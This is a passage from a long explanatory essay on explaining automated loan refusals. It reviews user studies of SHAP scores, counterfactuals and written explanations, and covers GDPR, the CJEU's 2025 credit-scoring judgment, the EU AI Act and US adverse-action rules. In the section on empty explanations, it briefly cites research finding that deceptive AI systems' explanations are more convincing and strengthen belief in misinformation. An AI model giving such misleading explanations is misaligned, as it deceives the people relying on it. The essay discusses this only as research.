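2. They saw 20 more houses without this help, and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. After each guess they saw the right answers and any explanation.
3. For each of 30 houses, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The researchers hid three of the ten features in half of these cases.

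In the first round, only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. The paper's claim that its results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges is too strong, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and the group with single values narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The task is also a doubtful test of understanding. The model's estimate was on the screen, so people could have done better by staying close to it without learning anything about how the model worked.

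The second round was a better test because participants had to predict the model's estimate themselves. None of the explanations made a significant difference. This doesn't conflict with VanNostrand and colleagues' finding that people understood ranges better than single values, because someone can understand a range for one house and still not know what the model would estimate for the next.

The third round measured reliance, which means acting on a system's output, regardless of how one feels about it. People who had seen ranges chose the model's estimate more often than those who had seen no explanation, while SHAP scores and single values had no significant effect. When some features were hidden, the difference disappeared and every group chose the model's estimate most of the time. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so using the model more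 was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they can't say whether ranges help people tell good estimates from bad ones or just make them more willing to accept both.

An earlier experiment found a small benefit from counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. During 40 practice cases, one group got counterfactuals, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three drinks' worth of alcohol instead of five. Another group got causal explanations, for example, that John was over the limit because he had drunk five. A control group got only the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

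Across both phases, people who saw counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who saw causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group, which saw no explanations. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in every 40. Part of that difference may come from seeing more examples rather than from how people think about counterfactuals. Each counterfactual describes a second case and its result, so this group saw twice as many examples during practice.

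Participants found counterfactual explanations much more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more, but counterfactuals didn't improve their predictions significantly more. They rated causal explanations lower on average than no explanation, though the difference wasn't significant. A lender that chose the type of explanation applicants liked best could therefore end up with one that taught them no more than the alternatives.

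Warren and colleagues didn't test importance scores. Röber and colleagues later found that counterfactuals with single values didn't help people predict their model's output. Their task was harder, since people had to predict a price from ten features instead of a yes or no from five.

The type of explanation can matter a great deal when only one type contains the information people need for the task. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, LIME weights helped people predict which way a model's output would move, but SHAP scores didn't. No type had such a clear advantage in the house-price and alcohol tasks. It therefore makes little sense to look for the best type of explanation before deciding what people should be able to do with it.

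### Does it matter whether the explanation is correct?

Researchers often judge explanation methods by how accurately they describe the model, assuming that more accurate explanations help people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 graduates from the UK and the US. Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One stretch of each line contained either a peak, which put the line in class A, or a valley, which put it in class B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed help to find the stretch that determined the class.

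A coloured overlay, like those importance methods produce for images, highlighted part of the line. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers moved it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
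|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, but there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A method that improves overlap from 55% to 70% might therefore look much better in a technical comparison but be no more useful to people.

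The average for the perfect overlay is also misleading, because few people scored close to it. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others were near 50%. The overlay showed people where to look, but many never worked out that peaks and valleys were what mattered. Similarly, Ana's scores could be perfectly accurate and direct her attention to her number of accounts, but she would still have to discover that three is best.

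Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted the AI well, only 12 described the pattern correctly, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known what to look for but been unable to put it into words. Still, someone who can predict a model may not be able to say what it does, which an applicant may need to do to dispute a decision.

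Asking people whether they understand an AI is a poor substitute for testing them. With 55% overlap, average accuracy was barely better than guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the overlay was perfect.

The study used no real model and had no group without an overlay, so it can't show whether a badly placed overlay is worse than none, or whether people would respond the same way to a list of incorrect scores.

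### Strangers' decisions and small rewards

The people in these experiments judged invented applicants, patients and drivers, or the prices of houses they weren't going to buy, so the decisions didn't affect them. Röber and colleagues paid participants £1.50 for a task that took about 25 minutes, and doing well only improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. Someone who has been refused a loan has more reason to read an explanation carefully, but may also be upset or eager to believe that there is an easy solution. They can also ask a friend or call the lender. We can't tell from these experiments which of these effects would be strongest.

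The larger studies all recruited participants from online platforms. In the 2025 study, more than a third had taken part in similar research before, and they tended to interpret the explanations better. Each study used a single task or setting and tested people in one session. None tracked whether participants later closed an account or applied again, so the number of wrong answers is not an estimate of how many people would act on a misreading.

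### Experts misread the scores too

Data scientists have more training and practice, and their employers depend on them to notice when a model is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two common tools, the standard SHAP software and one that displayed the curves of an additive model. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, all of whom had access to a tutorial.

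Survey respondents were asked what the score on each chart represented. For explanations of single cases, only 5.6% described it accurately, and 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete answer. About a quarter repeated the label on the axis, and 54.6% did not understand the score at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true results.

This task was different from the one in the 2026 interviews, where the untrained people all read the ranking of features correctly. People can rank features just by comparing the lengths of the bars, but to say what Ana's −15 means, they have to know about the reference group, which the chart doesn't explain.

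The 11 people the researchers observed had the more realistic task of exploring a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available.

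In the survey, about half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

Kaur and colleagues found that people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. The two tools explained different models, because running SHAP on the additive one wasn't practical, but the models were almost equally accurate. This is some evidence for choosing a model that people can read rather than explaining one that they can't.

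In 2024, Ragodos and colleagues found that many business researchers were still mistakenly presenting SHAP or LIME scores as facts about the data.

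## When an explanation justifies trust in a decision

People who misread an explanation may still find it reassuring. If the lender sends Ana her two importance scores, she may conclude that somebody looked into her case and that the refusal is probably right. She would then trust the decision more, perhaps without good reason.

### What makes trust warranted

Trust is confidence in a system or a decision, while reliance is acting on its output. A loan officer may distrust a program but rely on it because his employer requires him to. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes trust in an AI model as trust that some contract will hold, whether or not anyone has stated it. The lender's contract might be that its program applies the rule correctly, picks out people who will repay, or ignores an applicant's sex. Ana could trust the program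 to do one of these things and not the others.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines warranted trust as trust caused by the AI's trustworthiness. If Ana trusts the lender's program because the lender has an attractive website, her trust is unwarranted by this definition, even if the program happens to be sound. Woodward's test for causes suggests checking whether she would have trusted the program less if it had been unsound. If the website would have reassured her anyway, her trust is unwarranted.

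Trusting a system is also different from accepting one of its decisions. Suppose the lender's program is right about 95 applicants in 100. That is a reason to trust the program in general, but Ana may be one of the other five. The lender may have recorded five accounts when she holds three, or the program may have added up her points wrongly. Or it may have applied the rule correctly but refused someone who would have repaid. The rule may also count something it shouldn't, such as her sex. On the other hand, she could think the rule is foolish and still accept that it gives her 40 points.

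### An argument about scores and trust

The limits of importance scores suggest the following argument:

1. Trust in a decision is warranted only if there is a way to find out when the decision is wrong.
2. Finding that out requires an answer to a why or how question.
3. Importance scores alone do not answer those questions.
4. So if scores alone make someone trust a decision more, they do not warrant the extra trust.

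The conclusion is modest. Even if it is true, the decision may be right, and Ana may have other grounds for trusting it. The premises are stronger, and each needs some qualification.

### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that people can trust AI without explanations if experts verify its outputs by testing predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Patients rely on their doctors and pharmacists without knowing any pharmacology, and end users could rely on AI in the same way once experts they trust had verified it. They propose standard tests for each field, certificates recording how a system performed, audit trails, and panels of experts who can challenge the system's outputs.

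Jacovi and colleagues' account supports this, because it allows either a model's reasoning or its observed behaviour to warrant trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) adds that people may need to trust AI because explaining it is difficult. Careful testing can warrant that trust, but merely needing to trust AI doesn't. Ana therefore doesn't have to be able to detect a wrong decision herself, as long as somebody else can and she would hear about it.

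A record can still mislead people about what a system does. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model of who passes the American bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Predicting that everybody will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

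Lenders also can't tell from their records whether they wrongly refused an applicant, whereas doctors can often see that a drug isn't working. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and 57 of them repay. That is a good record for approvals, but it contains no evidence about whether the other 40 would have repaid.

It can also be hard to know where a system's track record will continue to hold. Afroogh and colleagues mention sepsis prediction models that detected patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease process. Such a model could do well in one hospital and fail in another with different routines, and somebody would have to find out how it works to know this in advance. Verification is a much better reason to trust a system than a list of importance scores, but it may itself require some explanation, and it doesn't show that the lender was right about Ana.

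### Finding mistakes without asking why

Some mistakes are obvious without an explanation of why or how a decision was made. If Ana sees "accounts: 5" in her file and knows that she holds three, she has found a mistake. Experts may already know the right answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged an AI's answers and rated how familiar they were with each problem. Those who knew the answer could check the AI without any explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Doctors use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form an opinion.

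Ana can check her own file, but she can't independently tell whether the lender should have approved her, and a refusal doesn't show whether the rule counted her sex. An auditor could test whether her sex made a difference by changing it on her file and running the program again. This would answer a question about why she was refused without needing an explanation from the lender. So the premise is reasonable for faults in how the program reached its decision, though not for every mistake.

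### Scores as a warning

Scores explain why a model's output differs from the reference average, and sometimes that is enough to expose a fault. A high score for accounts might lead her to check that entry and find the mistake. Developers can also spot a bad model from a high score for the word "Posting" or for a patient's ID number. Correll and colleagues left importance scores out of the explanations for their bar-exam model because the scores would have shown that it relied on race and gender.

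The absence of suspicious features in an explanation is a much weaker reason to trust a decision than their presence is to investigate it. A feature can affect decisions and still score near zero if its effects cancel out, and whoever builds a model can shape its explanations. A suspicious feature can also be a false alarm. Afroogh and colleagues describe a criminal justice model that seemed from an explanation to depend on race, but probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

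Experts can combine scores with what they already know. If that lets them tell whether a decision is wrong, their trust may be warranted, and the argument, which concerns scores alone, doesn't apply. However, experts can also trust an explanation too much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings how much they trusted different sources. Their average rating was 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.4 for their own marking and 8.8 for an AI with explanations. Several wrote that explanations had helped when they were unsure, but one participant performed poorly and appeared to have misplaced trust.

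Afroogh and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the AI and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations lowered accuracy further.

Users usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with the wavy lines, participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their performance only when the overlay was perfectly correct. When the overlay was faulty, and a warning would have been most useful, the ratings didn't indicate how well participants performed.

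### Do explanations help people reject wrong predictions?

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether their trust is warranted. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a loan-approval game and concluded that interactive counterfactuals are a promising way to build trust, but it relied on participants' self-reports. A better test compares what people do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong.

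Suppose an AI is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases. Its help raises people's accuracy by G points when it is right and lowers it by L points when it is wrong. The overall change is then

p × G − (1 − p) × L

If an explanation makes people follow the AI more often in every case, they accept more of its correct advice and more of its mistakes. Their accuracy improves if the AI is usually right, but they are no better at recognising when it is wrong. An explanation that helped them recognise mistakes would lead them to follow wrong advice less often, without reducing how often they follow correct advice by as much.

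*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explanations of individual predictions didn't improve people's decisions or make their trust more selective. In this study, the AI was right 75% of the time and people were right 63% of the time. The paper also re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations had seemed to help. With explanations, people in that experiment tended to accept more of the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and this improved their results because the AI was much better at the task.

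Xu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a much larger study. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether pictures showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged twelve pictures with and without help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

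| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

For the written explanation, the formula gives 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 = 7.7. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The heat map, the closest of the three to a list of importance scores, made little difference in either direction.

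Xu and colleagues call the lay participants' trust in the written explanations misplaced, because even poor explanations persuaded them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but when the AI was wrong, the extra harm from written explanations was significant. GPT-4V, a much older model than those now in use, wrote the explanations, and the researchers' instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Newer models might be either more or less persuasive.

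In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a picture. Without the AI, their first suggestion was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help added 21.5 points overall, and its wrong predictions did almost no harm. The researchers credit the physicians' expertise, but physicians who were so rarely right on their own had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with medical students on the same task is stronger evidence that expertise helped. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 points higher among students than among physicians.

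An MIT news article, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. Their average was 8.1 points higher with it than with a written explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. Physicians who saw the written explanations were also more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. So an explanation may help an expert know when to ask for a second opinion even if it doesn't improve her diagnosis.

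### Loan decisions and four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used a task closer to Ana's case. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy on test data. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar applications, SHAP scores, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right about only five of the eight.

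The researchers expected SHAP scores to help most, but neither SHAP scores nor counterfactuals significantly improved accuracy. Counterfactuals came closer (p = 0.015, against a preset threshold of p < 0.01), but the paper's statement that they "enhanced overall accuracy" is still too strong. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores.

Later analyses of the same data suggested that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right, but might also reduce their accuracy in those cases. These results are hard to reconcile because, in a yes-or-no task, following a correct prediction is the same as being right. They give some reason to study counterfactuals further, but they don't show that counterfactuals help people recognise bad predictions.

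The results for the individual applications are more worrying. On average, participants agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong (77% of cases) than when it was right (69%). Their decisions were right 52% of the time, but following the AI every time would have made them right 62.5% of the time.

This is partly because people followed the AI more when it reported high confidence, and it was highly confident in two of its three mistakes. But even when its confidence was low, people agreed with it 57% of the time when it was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong. With only eight applications, these percentages depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. They also combine people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's prediction, so they don't show that explanations caused the problem. Still, telling people the AI was 83% accurate did little to protect them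 when they met an unusual set of cases.

### Empty and irrelevant explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no useful information. For example, a lender might write, "We refused your application because our system found that it did not meet the conditions for approval." Placebo explanations can be used to test directly whether trust is warranted. If people trust a decision as much after a placebo as after a real explanation, the content of the real one probably isn't what persuaded them.

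The idea of placebo explanations comes from psychology. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz studied "placebic" information in interactions between people, and Malin Eiband and colleagues later studied its effect on trust in intelligent systems. According to Afroogh and colleagues, research has found that people show similar levels of trust whether explanations are genuine or placebos. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive systems can have a more dangerous effect by strengthening people's belief in misinformation.

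Correll and colleagues tested explanations that were accurate but irrelevant. Their 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that used only race and gender. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where the model was developed. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of similar candidates. Those profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

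People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in the study correctly described how the model worked.

The groups were small, and their ratings of the model's general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Since the explanations contained no importance scores, the study doesn't show that scores would have the same effect. It does show that an explanation can produce unwarranted trust even when every statement in it is true. A letter full of charts about her finances might similarly impress Ana, even if the lender's rule used none of the information in them.

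A plausible explanation doesn't always persuade people to follow an AI. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people used an AI's help to guess which songs had done well in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuitions. People have opinions about songs, so they may spot a bad reason more easily there than in a credit decision.

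The same researchers also found, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), that many participants in their online study spent little time on the explanations and didn't always consider them in detail. Even an excellent explanation can't help someone detect a mistake if she doesn't read it. If she trusts the decision more just because it comes with an explanation, one with no useful information would have had the same effect.

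### Giving reasons against the answer too

Some explanations help people avoid trusting wrong answers. In the 2026 study of false trust, explanations that gave both the merits and the demerits of an AI's answer produced the best performance and the least false trust. When participants couldn't solve a problem themselves, they also did better with a summary of the AI's reasoning, or with the full reasoning, than with the answer alone. In the skin-picture experiment, by contrast, laypeople with written explanations were more easily misled by a wrong AI. One likely reason for the difference is that an explanation written only to support a prediction gives readers little help in questioning it.

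The lender could apply this by including the main arguments against refusing Ana in her letter. It might tell her that an applicant with the same income and three accounts would have been approved, and that the program didn't consider whether she had repaid earlier loans. She could then judge whether the two extra accounts justified refusing her and whether the lender had missed something important. Nobody in these experiments was judging a decision about themselves, so we don't know whether refused applicants would use such information well. But it would at least give Ana something to check, unlike her two scores.

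## What the law requires a refused person to be told

Where Ana lives determines whether the lender has to give her anything to check. In the European Union, she can ask how the lender used her data to reach its decision, while in the United States she can ask for the main reasons for the decision. A lender could state those reasons correctly without explaining how it used her data.

### A right that lawyers disputed

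Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the lender is the "controller" because it decides how the data is used. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. State and colleagues list the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A lender that relies on the contract exception must still let Ana ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

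The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which is part of its preamble, and not in Article 22. Scholars disagree about whether the recital has any legal force. France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into their own laws. State and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision already implies a right to an explanation, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

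Article 15(1)(h), a second possible source of the right, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. That could mean a general description of the system or an account of what happened in one person's case. The second would tell Ana more about why she was refused.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this wording in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it couldn't. The court that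 had to enforce this decision didn't know what the company should disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU gave its judgment on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to a summary on Data Protection Hub, a full description of every step isn't enough either. The CJEU added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

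The judgment bases the right to an explanation on the GDPR's main text and requires the explanation to cover the person's own case. It doesn't settle what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and the Austrian court has to apply that interpretation to the dispute.

### What the lender could send Ana

Ana can see from her scores of −10 for income and −15 for accounts which data the lender used, although a feature that counted can also score 0, as Eva's income did. The scores don't show how the lender used the data, since Ben got the same scores for holding too few accounts, and they don't include the cutoff. An importance list alone therefore probably doesn't meet the requirements of the CJEU's judgment, but this is an interpretation of the judgment's general wording, and the court did not rule on SHAP.

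The counterfactual "we would have approved you with three accounts" fits the CJEU's remark about different data. But the court said only that such information could be appropriate, not that counterfactuals are compulsory or sufficient. This counterfactual doesn't reveal that the lender also used Ana's income, and the alternative "we would have approved you with an income of €4,500" leaves out her accounts. Neither shows how the lender calculated her points.

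The lender's formula contains all the information, but it is an algorithm, and someone who doesn't know what the bars in |accounts − 3| mean can't use it. A better letter would tell Ana that she got 30 points for her income and 10 for her five accounts, that approval takes 55, and that three accounts would have earned her 30 points. These three statements cover her data, how the lender used them, and how different data would have changed her score.

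Nobody can write such a letter about a model with hundreds of features and no readable formula, so the lender would have to summarise. The words "actually applied" then matter, because a simpler model that imitates the lender's is not the procedure the lender applied, however closely the two agree. A language model's account of its own reasons may not describe the procedure actually applied either.

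It is also unclear which "how" questions the duty covers. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes paragraph 66 of the judgment, on using a person's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile". This seems to include the cutoff if the program applies it automatically, because the cutoff turns Ana's points into a refusal. The wording less clearly covers the lender's reasons for choosing 10 points per €1,000. The Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European data protection authorities, recommended explaining how a profile is built, including any statistics used, and why it is relevant to the decision. But State and colleagues describe these recommendations as good practice, so Ana can't count on getting that information.

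### When the lender says the rule is secret

A lender may not want its competitors to learn its cutoff. Recital 63 of the GDPR says that the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but the Working Party has warned controllers not to use this as a reason to withhold all information.

Under the judgment, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

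Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because they reveal little about the model, so a secretive lender might prefer to send Ana only a single counterfactual. It can still do so if she is satisfied. But if she asks for the rest, under this procedure the lender can't decide for itself that its secrets matter more. An authority that sees the whole rule could also notice problems that Ana would not, although she would still have to argue her own case from whatever it let her see.

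### Legal experts look at SHAP and counterfactuals

State and colleagues asked legal experts who work on AI whether such explanations meet the GDPR's requirements. They gave the experts an invented case in which a customer applies to a bank for credit, and showed them several explanations of the bank's model. These included counterfactuals and SHAP scores, both for single decisions and for the model as a whole. Nine people completed the questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six.

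The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The results on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, which is a stricter test than whether it is true. Ana's SHAP scores are correct, but it is hard to see how she could use them in an objection, except to ask for more information.

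The study also notes that the bank, which chooses the explanation, may want to disclose as little as possible, while the customer may want grounds for a complaint. The researchers therefore ask, among other legal questions, whether people should be able to contest an explanation as well as a decision. For instance, Ana might accept that she scored 40 but object to the group of applicants the lender compared her with.

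The study's nine experts were hand-picked, so their views can't show what lawyers in general think. The study also came out shortly before the CJEU's judgment, so the experts couldn't consider the court's remark about different data, which gives counterfactuals some support. But the court also wants people to know which data the controller used and how, so the complaint about missing information still applies.

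### A second European right and its uncertain date

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* provides a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using the system) makes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system". The person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*. As with the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The lender's one-line rule may be too simple to be an AI system, but a machine-learning model that did the same job would be one.

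Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer looks at the program's score and then refuses Ana. The decision may no longer be solely automated, which would take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But it would still be based on the system's output, so Ana could ask what part the score played. An importance list would help explain the main elements of the decision by naming what the program considered, but it wouldn't show whether the officer followed the program or had doubts of his own. A counterfactual would show that the program would have given her 60 points with three accounts, but not what the officer would have done.

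Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, its original date, but the date from which people can use this right is less clear than it should be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, which the EU published on 24 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Omnibus postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other systems in the same category. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same sections and date. Article 86 isn't in those sections, and the provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone keep their original dates.

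The AI Act's right to an explanation may not yet be much use in practice. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so until then a lender could argue that it doesn't legally have a high-risk system to explain. The requirement that suppliers give deployers the information they need for an explanation is also postponed. A court might reject the lender's argument, but for now a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

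### American refusal notices

If Ana lived in the United States, she would rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and on Regulation B, which sets out the details. The rules on refusals are in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published with an official commentary by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to request them. These rules apply whether a program or a person made the decision.

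The lender must give Ana the principal reasons for refusing her. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. There is no set number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must also be factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of an applicant's car.

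The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes even closer to requiring an importance list. A lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it, listed in order of their effect on the score. Sending this list doesn't fulfil the lender's duty under ECOA, because the score may be only part of what the lender considered.

### How points become reasons

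The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose Ana's original reference group represents all applicants. Its members averaged 40 points for income and 25 for accounts, and Ana got 30 and 10. For the other method, the reference group can be Carla, Dan and Eva, who each passed with 60 points.

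| Applicants compared with Ana | Her points for income | Her points for accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 below average | 15 below average |
| Carla, Dan and Eva | 10 below average | 10 below average |
| Dan and Eva only | 15 below average | 5 below average |

The first row contains Ana's SHAP scores because, for a rule that adds up points, this method of selecting reasons is the same calculation as interventional SHAP with all applicants as the reference group. The second method changes the reference group, much as Merrick and Taly recommended. It ranks Ana's two factors equally, but if Carla hadn't applied, income would come first. The order hardly matters here because the lender can list both factors, but with 50 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of reference group could determine which factors an applicant is told about.

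A complex model may not give points for each factor, in which case a lender can't apply either method directly. The commentary also accepts any method that produces substantially similar results, and interventional SHAP seems a natural candidate. Conditional SHAP is riskier because it might attribute the refusal to a factor the model never used, and the reasons given must relate only to factors the lender scored.

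A counterfactual can fail to meet these rules because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. "We would have approved you with an income of €4,500" doesn't mention Ana's accounts, which are her largest shortfall in the table's first row. An importance list can therefore satisfy American law in cases where a counterfactual can't, although the counterfactual is closer to what the CJEU suggested.

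American law partly specifies where a lender's stated reasons must come from. Suppose the lender's staff reviewed everyone with 40 to 55 points by hand and refused Ana after that review. The reasons would have to come from both the scoring and the review. If she had been refused on points alone, they would have to come from the scoring.

### Why the reasons need not say what to change

The commentary says that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender may write "length of residence" when it means the applicant hasn't lived at her address long enough. It could therefore comply with the rule by sending Ana and Ben the same notice, "number of credit accounts; income", although Ana needs fewer accounts and Ben needs more. Such notices may seldom help people get approved, since fewer than a quarter of Cheon and colleagues' SHAP lists named a feature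 that could have reversed the decision by itself.

This is an odd result given what the notices are for. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB wrote that the notices help prevent and identify discrimination, and let people improve their credit status or correct lenders' mistakes. A short list of reasons exposes mistakes and discrimination reasonably well. Ana would know to check the number of accounts on her file, and a notice that gave "marital status" as a reason would be evidence of an unlawful refusal. Improving her credit status is harder, because she needs to know whether to increase or reduce the number of accounts, and by how much.

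The rule doesn't stop a lender from listing both reasons and then telling Ana that three accounts would have been enough, with a warning that the lender's criteria may change before she applies again. She would then know that her income had counted too, which avoids the main weakness of a counterfactual on its own.

### The withdrawn guidance on AI

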